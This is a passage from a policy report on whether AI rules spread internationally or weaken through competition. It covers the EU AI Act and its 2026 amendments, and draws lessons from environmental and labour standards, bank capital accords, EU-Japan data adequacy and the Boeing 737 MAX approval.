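3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so that a firm that meets them usually meets the others too.
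4. The rules cover something that cannot easily leave, such as sales to European consumers.
5. Firms find it costly to make one version of the product for Europe and another for everyone else.

European rules can spread in two ways. In a *de facto* Brussels effect, firms apply the European rule to what they sell worldwide. In a *de jure* effect, other governments copy the rule into their own law. Only the *de jure* effect strengthens a national rule. The *de facto* effect may protect people in a country that has no AI law, but that country's authorities can do nothing if a firm later stops applying the European rule there.

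Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the most detailed early forecast for AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They thought both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto effect mainly among large American technology companies whose products the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI in medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal tools. They expected less of it for credit scoring and government systems, because those markets are more regional.

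Siegmann and Anderljung also identified four routes to the de jure effect. A government may think the EU's law is a good model, or the EU may promote it in international negotiations. The EU may also offer trade benefits in return for similar rules. And firms that already follow the European rule worldwide are less likely to resist when their own government adopts it, because the change costs them little. This last route is the closest to what happened with cars.

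### How well AI meets the first four conditions

Market size is the easiest condition to meet. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) thought large platforms were unlikely to give up millions of European users. GovAI's launch data mostly support this view, since the companies delayed or withheld some releases but did not leave the European market.

The EU's capacity to regulate AI looked strong in 2024, when Almada and Radu pointed to its expert group on AI, its hiring of specialists and its decades of experience with product safety law. Since then the EU has struggled to put the AI Act into practice. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for the technical standards on high-risk AI and then an extended deadline in August. A company that follows these standards is presumed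 to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on how providers manage quality. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead referred developers to a voluntary code of practice. A foreign government can copy the legal text of the high-risk rules, but most of the technical detail does not exist yet.

The Act is strict only in some areas. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and manage systemic risks. It imposes little more than disclosure duties on most other AI. Some countries have proposed stricter rules for particular uses, such as recommending content online. Almada and Radu therefore expected a Brussels effect only where the Act is strict.

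The fourth condition holds fairly well because the Act applies to systems sold in the EU and has an unusually broad scope. It also covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. Consumers are unlikely to leave the EU because of chatbot prices, but Siegmann and Anderljung noted that some business customers might move operations abroad and that investors might fund other markets first.

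However, a firm can sometimes avoid the strict requirements without leaving. Almada and Radu point out that a provider in a high-risk field may conclude, under the Act's criteria, that its own system is not high-risk, and no outside body has to confirm this. A developer of a very large general-purpose model has less freedom to avoid the stricter duties, because the amount of computing used in training or a decision by the Commission can make them apply.

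### Whether developers can split their products by region

The fifth condition is the most uncertain for AI. Suppose a developer has already built a version of its product that complies with European law. If it sells that version everywhere, it pays more of any compliance cost that grows with the number of users, and it may lose customers who preferred the unrestricted product. If it keeps a second version for the rest of the world, it must pay to maintain both.

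For example, suppose a company would spend $30 million a year to maintain a second version of its product for users outside Europe, while giving those 200 million users the European version would cost 5 cents each, or $10 million. If the European restrictions also lose the company $5 million in sales, selling the European version everywhere costs $15 million in total, so it does that. If the restrictions lose it $40 million, the total is $50 million, and the company keeps two versions. A rule is therefore most likely to spread if complying with it is a one-off expense that customers hardly notice.

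Some safety duties for frontier models fit that description. Training a model is so expensive that few developers would train a separate one for Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung call this kind of split "early forking", in which a company changes something fundamental early in development and then maintains two technical systems. Smaller companies usually build on a large developer's model, so they can't easily create a European version of the underlying model either. Once a developer has tested a model for dangerous capabilities, it doesn't have to repeat the test for each country, and the findings are just as relevant to a user in Brazil as to one in Europe.

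Features around the model, such as content filters, labels and age checks, are much easier to vary by country. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would keep labels on AI-generated content worldwide, though their reason was that removing them might look dishonest, not the engineering cost. The argument is even weaker for bans. Almada and Radu found no reason for the market to spread the Act's bans, because a company that withdraws a prohibited system from Europe can go on selling it wherever it is legal.

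Developers can also vary launch dates. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that firms might enter other markets first and take on European compliance costs later. This matters when a rule requires testing before release. If a developer launches in the United States in March and does the European tests in May, Americans have used an untested model for two months, although they still benefit if the tests lead to a fix. In GovAI's data, such delays became rarer over time.

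The upward pull should therefore be strongest for rules on how developers build, test and document models, and weakest for rules on what users see or which products a company may sell. That is fairly encouraging for frontier safety, since many proposed requirements cover development, testing and documentation.

### What has happened since the forecast

The forecast about high-risk systems is still largely untestable because the EU has postponed those rules until at least December 2027. Siegmann and Anderljung did better on general-purpose models. The original proposal had no special duties for these models, but the two researchers anticipated that lawmakers might add some and that developers might build compliance into the models by default. Lawmakers did add duties, which have applied since August 2025. It is harder to establish whether developers have changed their behaviour outside Europe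 as a result. GovAI's data show when a model reached Europe but not whether the company made it safer elsewhere.

Governments have copied the Act less than its supporters hoped, and half the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' survey had no binding rule on general-purpose AI. Canada borrowed from the Act for a bill that later died, and California has passed its own AI law. In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (January 2025), Almada expected the Act to have only a limited reach as a global standard. But two years is a short time for legislation to spread, and California's car rules took decades to reach the rest of the United States.

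### How a strict rule can spread in a weaker form

Even a successful Brussels effect might not spread all the protection the EU intends. Almada and Radu note that the EU can't pass a general law to protect fundamental rights, but it can harmonize rules for its internal market. It therefore wrote the AI Act largely as a product safety law, modeled on its rules for toys and machines, and added the protection of rights to that framework.

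Product safety law treats a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Almada and Radu argue that this suits injuries better than violations of rights, some of which are hard to measure or build up from many small harms. For instance, a hiring tool that slightly disfavours older applicants might do little damage at one company but exclude people from work if every employer in a city uses it. The Act also leaves providers and private standards bodies to turn abstract legal requirements into technical ones, and they may settle questions about rights with little public debate.

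If companies then apply the Act worldwide, buyers may assume that a compliant product respects rights, and developers may neglect whatever the technical requirements leave out. Governments with little technical expertise may also copy the Act along with its gaps. Almada and Radu consider this the less likely of the two problems, because most countries are free to add rights-based rules that the EU could not.

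Their clearest example of pressure on other rules is the AI convention drafted by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of forty-six states. The draft set out principles for AI in general, while the EU's AI Act concentrates on high-risk systems. In November 2022 the EU's governments authorized the Commission to negotiate, and a draft of the Commission's negotiating instructions called for a convention fully compatible with the AI Act. Even a strict law can limit other rules if the jurisdiction that wrote it insists that nobody go further. The EU had the most developed law, and its demand for compatibility could have limited a treaty that was broader in some respects.

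Copying the Act, even with its gaps, increases protection in a country that would otherwise have passed no AI law, but it could reduce protection in a country that had planned a stronger law on discrimination. Almada and Radu show how that reduction could happen, but they wrote before the Act took effect and do not show that it has happened.

### When the great powers disagree

Summarizing his book *All Politics Is Global* in Cato Unbound (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that agreement among the largest economies is both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. He counted the United States and the EU as the great powers of the time, because power over regulation comes from market size. In his account, the great powers agree when the benefits of common rules exceed the cost of changing their existing ones. That cost is highest when domestic groups have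 invested heavily in the old rules and can't easily move into another business.

The United States and the EU agreed on stricter rules for finance but not for genetically modified crops. After the financial crises of the 1990s, both promoted stricter financial standards through small clubs of rich countries, even though many developing countries faced high costs in meeting them. The EU also kept tightening its rules on genetically modified crops, but its large market and strict rules were not enough to make the United States follow, and the rest of the world split between the two.

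In a 2007 reply in Cato Unbound, Ann Florini argued that Drezner badly overstated his case, particularly by dismissing the influence of companies, campaign groups and smaller states. The Brussels effect challenges his theory in a similar way, since it works through companies' decisions and doesn't need Washington's consent. The two theories may apply to different duties. If a developer can't sensibly vary a safety test by region, European rules can affect American users without an American law. If it can vary the product, as with a feature or a banned use, Europe and the United States can keep rival rules for years, and importers have to choose between them.

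In AI, the United States also has power beyond the size of its market, because most of the leading developers are based there. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect American legislation to be stricter than Europe's. Yet the American order that shut down Fable affected users everywhere, without any other country copying an American law.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

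In 2026 the EU relaxed parts of its own law. The Commission proposed the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June, and the member states' governments followed on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, and the table gives the main dates.

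| Subject | Original rule | After the amendments | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exam scoring and some public services | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Not yet applicable |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2027 | Applies from 2 August 2028 | Not yet applicable |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on sale before August 2026 | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Applies from 2 December 2026 | Applicable |
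| Systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Applicable |
| AI literacy of staff | Firms must ensure it | Firms must take measures to support it | Applicable in the softer form |
| Eight original bans, including social scoring | Apply from 2 February 2025 | Dates unchanged | Applicable |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Apply from 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Duties and dates unchanged | Applicable, with fines |

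The amendments also narrowed the law's coverage. An AI component that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The amendments moved machinery to a list of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply only indirectly, through the machinery law. They also let somewhat larger companies use the simplified paperwork previously reserved for small ones.

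Enforcement became stronger in one area. The Commission's AI Office is now the main supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot made by the model's developer. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and fine the company. Overall, on the five dimensions of stringency, the high-risk rules start later and cover somewhat less, a few requirements are softer, there is one new ban, and some enforcement is tougher.

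Parliament and the member states rejected some of the Commission's more lenient ideas. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. The proposal would also have moved the literacy duty from companies to governments and the Commission, and abolished the duty to register a system that its provider had judged not to be high-risk. The final law keeps the registration duty but requires less information.

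### When the leader relaxes its own rule

The Commission replies to critics that the amendments simplify the law "without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". It described its proposal as technical and said that it changed neither the range of AI systems covered nor the substantive requirements on them. For the same reason it did no impact assessment, saying that there were no real policy options to compare. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) repeats in its preamble that the changes do not reduce protection, and gives late standards and slow preparations in the member states as reasons for the changes.

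This is a reasonable defence of the law's content. Most of the high-risk requirements survive, and companies would have struggled to meet them in August 2026 without standards or approved bodies to assess compliance. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly buy the EU time. This complaint is useful evidence that the cuts were shallow because it comes from a critic who wanted deeper ones.

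The defence is weaker on timing and coverage. If a biased system rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant will not have the protection that the original schedule promised. The delay will also matter after the high-risk rules begin, because they cover systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in early 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting them, although suppliers to public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission's claim about coverage referred to its own proposal, before the machinery exemption became part of the final law.

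A government that tightens its law to match a strict partner may also come under pressure to loosen it when the partner does. Suppose country B copied country C's five safety tests, with the same start date, because firms would have to run them for C anyway. B's law would then cost those firms almost nothing extra. But if C postpones its tests by sixteen months, B becomes the only country that requires them, and firms that want to sell there have to bear the whole cost for B's smaller market. B then has a reason to postpone as well.

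Pressure for interoperability doesn't seem to explain the EU's retreat very well. The official reasons are domestic and fit the record of missed deadlines, although the Commission also wanted to make Europe more competitive, which could include keeping up with countries that regulate less. If the aim had been to match the United States on frontier models, the duties on their developers would have been an obvious place to cut. Developers would also find those duties the hardest to confine to Europe, yet they stayed in force.

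## What studies of environmental and labour rules found about races to the bottom

AI laws are too new for a statistical test of whether countries weaken one another's rules. Pollution and workers' rights are the closest fields with decades of data on many countries. A race to the bottom should be easier to find in these fields than in AI, because a factory can move to a country with lax rules and keep selling in one with strict rules.

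### Written environmental law became stricter

Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, followed forty environmental policies from 1970 to 2000 in twenty-four countries, all European except the United States, Japan and Mexico. National experts recorded whether each country had a given policy, which instrument it used (such as an emissions limit or a tax) and, for about half of the policies, the exact limit or rate. On average, 11 percent of the countries had a given policy in 1970, and 78 percent had it in 2000. Denmark went from one policy to thirty-nine, and the United States from four to seventeen. Governments also tightened many of their limits.

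To find out what drove this, the researchers compared all 276 pairs of countries and scored how similar each pair's policies were. Average similarity rose from 4 to 56 percent. Trade had no clear effect on how fast a pair converged, though heavy trade should have sped convergence if competition had been responsible. The estimate was 0.69, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance alone could move it) of 0.61. Researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they rely on it. Belonging to the same international institutions did have a clear effect, through both binding commitments and regular exchange of information. Shared EU membership added about three percentage points of convergence per decade, though that estimate was less certain.

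The findings on factory waste water fit the race-to-the-bottom theory least well. Limits on copper, lead, chromium and zinc make domestic production more expensive but don't affect imports, so the theory predicts that competing governments would keep them loose. No international rule required the limits. Yet the share of countries with them rose from 25 percent to 96 percent, and the limits became stricter, with Hungary, for instance, copying Germany's.

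The study has weaknesses. Environmental policy hardly existed in 1970, so governments had few standards to lower. The comparison of pairs explains why policies became more similar, not why they became stricter. Governments may also have agreed on common rules because they saw a race coming, in which case competition would have mattered even though trade showed no effect. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) found some support for this when they extended the data to 2005. Standards still rose, and countries sought to harmonize rules internationally when competition was imminent.

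The biggest gap is that the researchers measured laws and not whether governments enforced them. Holzinger and colleagues warned that a race to the bottom could still exist in enforcement. A government that lags behind its neighbours can improve its reputation by passing a strict law, and then save its industry money by not enforcing it.

### American states and federal pollution law

American states enforce the same federal pollution law, so a race to the bottom between them should show up in how they respond to each other's enforcement. A state that enforces the law more strictly than its competitors should relax when they do, but a state that is already the most lenient should not react when its competitors become stricter, since it has no business to lose. A state that responds equally to stricter and weaker enforcement elsewhere is probably imitating its neighbours rather than racing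 them.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for a race to the bottom in states' yearly enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to enforcement in the states with which they compete for investment, but they did not respond more strongly when that enforcement was weaker. The political science site Good Authority cited the study as a reason to doubt fears of a race. Enforcement is hard to measure in any such study. A state whose firms obey the law has less to punish, and may look lenient for that reason.

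Other evidence suggested that competition did influence officials. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* used a survey of state environmental managers and found that they were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, measured the gap between each state's enforcement of surface-mining rules and that of its regional competitors, and found that the competitors' enforcement systematically affected the state's own.

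Konisky and Woods later returned to the question together, using thirty-five years of data on mining and air pollution. This time they found the lopsided pattern, and they describe the evidence as robust. For mining, the effect was stronger under Republican presidents, perhaps because those administrations supervised the states less closely. The earlier study that had cast doubt on the race covered a different period, and it included water and hazardous waste but not mining. It therefore isn't clear whether states changed their behaviour or whether the race was always confined to certain industries.

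Economic competition between states has also affected written law. Many states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021) studied when states adopted these laws and how broad they made them, and found that two forms of this competition drove their spread. The laws assure firms that the state won't go beyond federal requirements. The result is closer to regulatory chill than to a race, because the federal minimum stays in place and the state gives up the power to exceed it.

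### Labour laws follow customers, and enforcement may follow competitors

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, trace worries about a race to the bottom in labour standards back to the French statesman Jacques Necker in 1788. Rigorous tests began only in the mid-2000s, when researchers had data on how governments actually treated workers.

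Two of the main studies use the same data, collected by the political scientists Layna Mosley and Saika Uno. They searched reports by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and a trade union federation for thirty-seven types of violation of union rights. Some violations are in the law itself, such as a ban on strikes, and others are in practice, such as the murder of a union organizer, so researchers can score a country's labour laws and practices separately. The two scores are only weakly related, so a country with good laws may well treat its unions badly.

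Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) tested whether countries that compete for foreign investment respond to one another's labour standards, using data on 135 countries over seventeen years (*A race to the bottom in labor standards?*). A longer working version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), covers 148 countries from 1985 to 2002. It compares each country's labour standards score with the average score of all the others, giving more weight to larger economies. When that average fell by one point, a country's own score fell by about 0.41 points.

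Most of this response was in labour practices rather than laws. The estimate was 0.37 for practices and 0.13 for laws, and the second was too small to distinguish from zero. Laws did respond when Davies and Vadlamannati gave more weight to richer or more open economies, so the difference between laws and practices is one of degree. The response was concentrated in countries whose standards were already weak. Ratifying the ILO's two main conventions on union rights was associated with better laws but worse practices. They suggest that some governments pass labour laws to look good and then let firms ignore them.

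Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, compared ninety developing countries from 1986 to 2002 with the countries they exported to, rather than with their competitors. For each exporter, they averaged the importers' labour scores, weighted by export volume. They expected an upward pull like that of California's car rules. When the importers' labour laws scored one point higher, the exporter's own laws scored about 0.3 points higher three years later. How much a country traded overall made no clear difference.

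The estimate for practices was only 0.13, and it appeared only after three years. It disappeared when Greenhill and colleagues allowed for changes that affected all countries in a given year. The result for laws held up under that check and under a test of the reverse explanation, that buyers prefer countries with good labour laws. For this test, they replaced actual exports with exports predicted from distance, size, language and similar factors, which a country's recent treatment of unions can't have caused.

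Together, the two studies suggest that a government might pass the labour law its customers want to see but enforce it no more strictly than its rivals do. However, this conclusion depends on reading one positive estimate as an upward pull and another as a downward pull.

### Why moving together does not prove a race

Suppose two countries each score 20 for labour rights. Their scores move together whether both fall to 15 or both rise to 25, so a statistical test that measures only the link between the scores gives the same result in both cases.

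Average labour scores fell during the years that both studies covered. Davies and Vadlamannati therefore concluded that the link they had found was a race to the bottom. Greenhill and colleagues concluded that strict customers had slowed the decline, reasoning that a government is unlikely to weaken its labour laws just to suit a lax customer. That argument is sensible, but it isn't based on their data. They acknowledge that their estimate can't separate upward from downward pressure, and a significant minority of the countries they studied exported to markets with weaker standards than their own.

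Countries can also move together without influencing one another. A world recession might lead many governments to restrict unions in the same year. Or the organizations that report violations might become more thorough, which would lower every country's score even if none treated workers worse. A common remedy is to measure each country against the average for that year. When Davies and Vadlamannati did this, their estimate changed from 0.41 to −5.8, which would mean that countries reacted sharply in the opposite direction.

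They argue that the method produces this implausible number. Each country is compared with an average that excludes its own score, so a country with a high score automatically faces a lower average than its neighbours do. They also point out that different groups of countries had similar downward trends but responded to one another to different degrees, which a shared trend alone would not explain. These are fair points, but the main result still relies on the strong assumption that a straight-line trend captures everything that affected all countries at once.

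Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested for a downward race by keeping only the cases in which the labour practices of a country's competitors had got worse. They also identified competitors more carefully, by how similar their exports were and how much they sold, so China has far more weight as a competitor of Cambodia than Cambodia has as a competitor of China. They ran the test on 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and, with a second measure of workers' rights, on 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. A race to the bottom would produce a clearly positive estimate. The first estimate was 0.004 (standard error 0.025) and the second was −0.025 (standard error 0.060), neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero. One variant, which sorted exports into only ten broad categories, gave weak signs of a race, but those categories group together goods as different as cork and steel.

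The researchers also tested indirectly for regulatory chill. If governments hold back improvements to their rules for fear of their rivals, they should go ahead once those rivals improve theirs. They found no sign of this. However, the test would not detect a government that holds back because it fears losing a product whatever its rivals do, and that fear is the most relevant to a country that imports AI.

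This is the strongest evidence against a race in labour standards, but it covers only competition between exporters. Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for investment, so their finding could still be right. Globalization could also raise standards overall even if competition pushes them down a little. In the theoretical model in Im and McLaren's *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, trade makes countries richer, which leads them to choose stricter labour standards than they would in isolation. But when more countries then join the world economy, a country's standards can rise or fall, depending on which countries it competes with.

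### Products, production and enforcement

Greenhill and colleagues distinguish product standards, which concern the physical features of a good, from process standards, which concern how it is made. A limit on car exhaust is a product standard. It applies equally to imported and domestic cars, and an inspector can measure the exhaust at the border. A rule on how a clothing factory treats its workers is a process standard. No inspector can tell from a T-shirt whether the factory allowed a union, and world trade law generally does not let a country refuse the T-shirt on those grounds, except for goods made by prisoners. Domestic factories therefore bear a cost that their foreign rivals may avoid.

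In the environmental data, written rules spread for both products and production processes, although one would expect process standards to fall while product standards rose. By 2000, all twenty-four countries limited carbon monoxide from cars, and twenty-three limited metals in factories' waste water. The signs of weakness appear in enforcement. Developing countries' labour practices hardly followed those of their customers, and American states seem to have relaxed their enforcement of mining and air-pollution law when their competitors did.

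Most of these findings about enforcement concern production rules. None of the studies compares how product and production rules are enforced in the same countries, so it is hard to say how much of the weak enforcement comes from the kind of rule and how much from the difficulty of seeing whether anyone applies it.

Cambodia shows that a production rule can hold if outsiders can inspect the factory. From 1999 to 2004, the United States let Cambodia export more clothing in return for enforcing its own labour laws, and ILO monitors checked the factories. The offer was valuable because clothing and textiles brought in 80 percent of Cambodia's export earnings. Greenhill and colleagues report that compliance was incomplete, but studies found a high level of respect for union rights.

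### Which AI safety duties are most exposed

None of these studies covers AI, so the conclusions drawn from them here are inferences. The studies also average over dozens of countries. Only a few countries host frontier AI developers, so a decision by one of those governments could matter more than any average.

The distinction between product and production rules differs slightly from the one between sale-based and location-based rules, because a sale-based rule can regulate production. For example, a country can refuse to admit a model unless its developer, including one based abroad, has protected it against theft. The country may have full power to set this condition but be unable to check whether the developer meets it.

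| Duty | What an authority has to check | Can an importing country check it alone? | Where it would probably weaken first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The model and the developer's test records | Mostly, if it has the expertise | Authorities accept fewer or later tests |
| Incident reporting | Events among users and inside the company | Only events among users | Companies leave out internal incidents |
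| Security inside a laboratory | Premises, staff and networks | Rarely | Inspections become rare or superficial |
| Limits on internal use | What a company does with models it has not released | Hardly at all | Host countries do not enforce limits, or never adopt them |

Pre-release testing is the duty most like a limit on car exhaust, because an authority can test a company's model itself instead of relying on the company's results. Some checks need the developer's help, such as tests of a version without safeguards, and a small ministry with no evaluators can't check much, however strict its law is. But the duty applies equally to domestic and foreign models, and a government gains little by relaxing it unless it fears that developers will stay away.

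Some incident reports are easier to check than others. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, local patients, doctors and journalists can notice, and the authority can compare their accounts with the company's report. A theft of model files, or alarming behaviour during an in-house test, may leave no trace outside the company. Reporting costs little, so companies have little reason to spend money on getting the duty repealed. They are more likely to interpret "incident" narrowly, which an importing country would find hard to detect.

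Security inside a laboratory is clearly part of production. A developer probably runs one security system for all its markets, so the pull toward stricter rules should be strong. But security duties can also be the hardest to check from abroad, and a rule that spreads on paper may change little about how the laboratory protects its model.

An importing country could ask for an auditor's certificate, but the certificate's value depends on who chooses the auditor. Greenhill and colleagues cite research on a voluntary programme against child labour in the Indian carpet industry. In that programme, firms hired and paid their own monitors, which gave them a reason to pick the least strict one. The laboratory's home government can send its own inspectors. It may be tempted to go easy on a valuable employer, but it also has a strong interest in protecting the country's most capable models from foreign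 spies.

Of the four, limits on internal use are the most exposed to a race to the bottom. A developer might use a new model for its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it at all, which leaves an importing country with no product to test or refuse. The importing country could threaten to exclude the developer's other models, but it would first have to learn about the internal use. In practice these limits depend on the host country, and host countries that compete for valuable developers may end up in the version of the two-country game where both have lax rules.

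## What happened when countries agreed common rules or accepted each other's approvals

The governments in these studies set their rules separately, taking their rivals or customers into account. Governments have also negotiated common rules or agreed to rely on one another's approvals for bank capital, personal data, aircraft and food. The results differ considerably between the four fields, and much of the difference is due to the terms of the agreements.

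### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have invested plus the profits they have left in the bank, and it absorbs losses on bad loans before depositors lose anything. Holding more capital makes a bank safer but usually less profitable. A country that lets its banks hold little capital therefore gives them an advantage over foreign competitors, so one would expect countries to keep lowering their requirements to compete.

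*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) describes how formal minimum capital requirements spread to countries such as Britain and the United States, which adopted theirs in 1981. Banks in those countries then had a reason to want foreign rivals held to a similar rule. In July 1988 the Basle Committee, made up of central banks and supervisors from twelve rich countries, agreed on one. Its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) gives the aims as making international banking sounder and reducing unfair competition between banks from different countries.

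The accord required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. A bank calculated its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each loan by a weight between 0 and 100 percent and adding up the results. For example, suppose a bank had lent $100 million each to private companies (weight 100 percent), home buyers (50 percent) and the governments of rich countries (0 percent). Its risk-weighted assets would be $150 million, so it would need $12 million of capital, at least $6 million of it core.

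The 8 percent ratio was a minimum, and Jackson and colleagues report that British and American supervisors set higher ratios for individual banks. The committee also said it expected existing standards not to erode while weaker banks caught up, which addressed the worry that a common minimum would lower standards in the countries above it.

The members compromised on the definition of capital. One of them wanted to count only core capital, but the accord also let banks count 45 percent of the unrealized gains on shares they owned, which mattered most in Japan. A bank that had bought shares for ¥100 billion and saw them rise to ¥300 billion could count ¥90 billion of the gain as capital. If the shares then fell to ¥150 billion, the bank lost ¥67.5 billion of that capital, even if none of its loans had gone bad. Japanese share prices fell heavily from 1990, which reduced the banks' capital.

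Even so, the average capital ratio at major banks in these countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996, and it rose most in countries that had started near or below 8 percent. Banks mostly raised their ratios by adding capital, not by cutting their lending. Jackson and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers and could not show conclusively that the accord was the cause, because investors were also pressing weak banks to strengthen themselves. But the accord and investor pressure probably reinforced each other, since a common ratio made weak banks easier for investors to spot.

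Banks also learned to work around the rule. A loan to a solid manufacturer and a loan to a struggling one both carried a weight of 100 percent, so both required $8 of capital per $100 lent. A bank could sell the safe loan, keep the risky one that paid more interest, and report the same ratio as before. The unchanged rule therefore protected depositors less than it appeared to. Banks sold some loans through securitization, which means packaging them into securities for investors. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank holding companies had about $200 billion of such securities outstanding, not counting mortgages. That was more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans on average, although banks also had other reasons to securitize. Jackson and colleagues concluded that for some banks the ratio had begun to lose its meaning.

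### Personal data

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. The European Commission can lift the restriction for a country with an adequacy decision, a form of equivalence based on a finding that the country protects such data about as well as the EU does. Japan obtained an adequacy decision in January 2019.

The EU and Japan both wanted the deal for commercial as well as privacy reasons. *Europe and Japan Towards the Future* (Gerlach and Keustermans, 2019) describes it as a complement to their trade agreement. The Commission advertised access to Japan's 127 million consumers, according to Digital Watch's *EU Japan Adequacy Decision* (2019).

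Japan already had a data protection law, but the EU wanted stronger protections, so Japan adopted supplementary rules for data arriving from the EU. The rules, annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019), widen the definition of sensitive data, make it easier for people to exercise their data rights, and set stricter conditions for sending the data on to a third country. Japan also gave assurances about its own authorities' access to Europeans' data, according to the law firm Hunton's *European Commission Adopts Japan Adequacy Decision* (2019).

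Japan also belongs to a less demanding scheme, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules run by Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of economies around the Pacific. An approved certifier checks a company's privacy practices against a common list of requirements. Joining had not required Japan to make the changes that the EU later demanded, and the EU did not accept the certificate as sufficient protection for Europeans' data leaving Japan for a third country. Japan could belong to both schemes because the APEC requirements are a minimum, so it was free to offer the EU stronger protections.

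Japan therefore did more for a strict partner than for a lenient one, but only for the partner's citizens. Ropes & Gray's *EU and Japan Reciprocal Adequacy Decisions Create the World's Largest Area* (2019) explains that the additional safeguards apply to the data of Europeans. A Japanese patient whose records never left Japan gained nothing from the wider definition of sensitive data. Some companies may have found it simpler to apply the European safeguards to all their data, but the agreement did not require this.

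The EU had leverage because it could refuse Japan an adequacy decision. After a refusal, companies could still have transferred data under special contracts, but at greater expense. The law firm White & Case points out that adequacy decisions are not permanent and that the EU reviews them. If Japan relaxed its safeguards, the EU could withdraw its decision.

### Aircraft approval

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, its aviation authority has to approve the design. To avoid repeating every test, authorities rely heavily on the authority in the manufacturer's home country. The EU and the United States have a formal agreement to do this. It resembles mutual recognition of testing, although each side still issues its own approval.

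The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it the same month. Under their agreement, EASA concentrated on new features that the FAA and Boeing had pointed out and on differences between European and American rules. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that nobody had adequately highlighted one new function, MCAS, as novel or critical. MCAS was software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, and it relied on a single sensor. It activated wrongly on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

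The FAA did not understand the system well either. It asked experts from nine foreign authorities, NASA and its own staff to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Some of the FAA engineers overseeing Boeing had limited experience of key technical features. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who carried out checks for the FAA. Boeing had made MCAS much more aggressive during development, but parts of the safety paperwork still described the earlier version.

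European passengers were therefore relying on EASA, which relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing. The reviewers objected to delegation without enough oversight, not to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise.

A common rule also contributed. Aviation authorities had harmonized their rules for approving modified versions of older aircraft. A manufacturer had to show that the changed parts, and parts affected by the changes, met current standards, but in every country that shared the rule it could leave some inherited parts under older ones. The 737 dates from 1967. EASA says that the latest standard would have led Boeing to install a modern, centralized cockpit warning system, but under the older standard it could keep the existing design. The reviewers recommended that the FAA and its foreign counterparts revise the common approach to assess each change for its effect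 on the whole aircraft.

After the crashes, authorities around the world grounded the aircraft. EASA spent more than twenty months on its own assessment rather than simply accepting the FAA's conclusions. It reviewed the whole flight control system and found that a fault in one bundle of wires could also push the nose down. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service. EASA also prohibited a type of precision landing approach because Boeing had not run suitable tests and EASA's own simulator tests were not good enough to justify allowing it. Boeing agreed to improve the sensor system, first in a later model and then in aircraft already flying.

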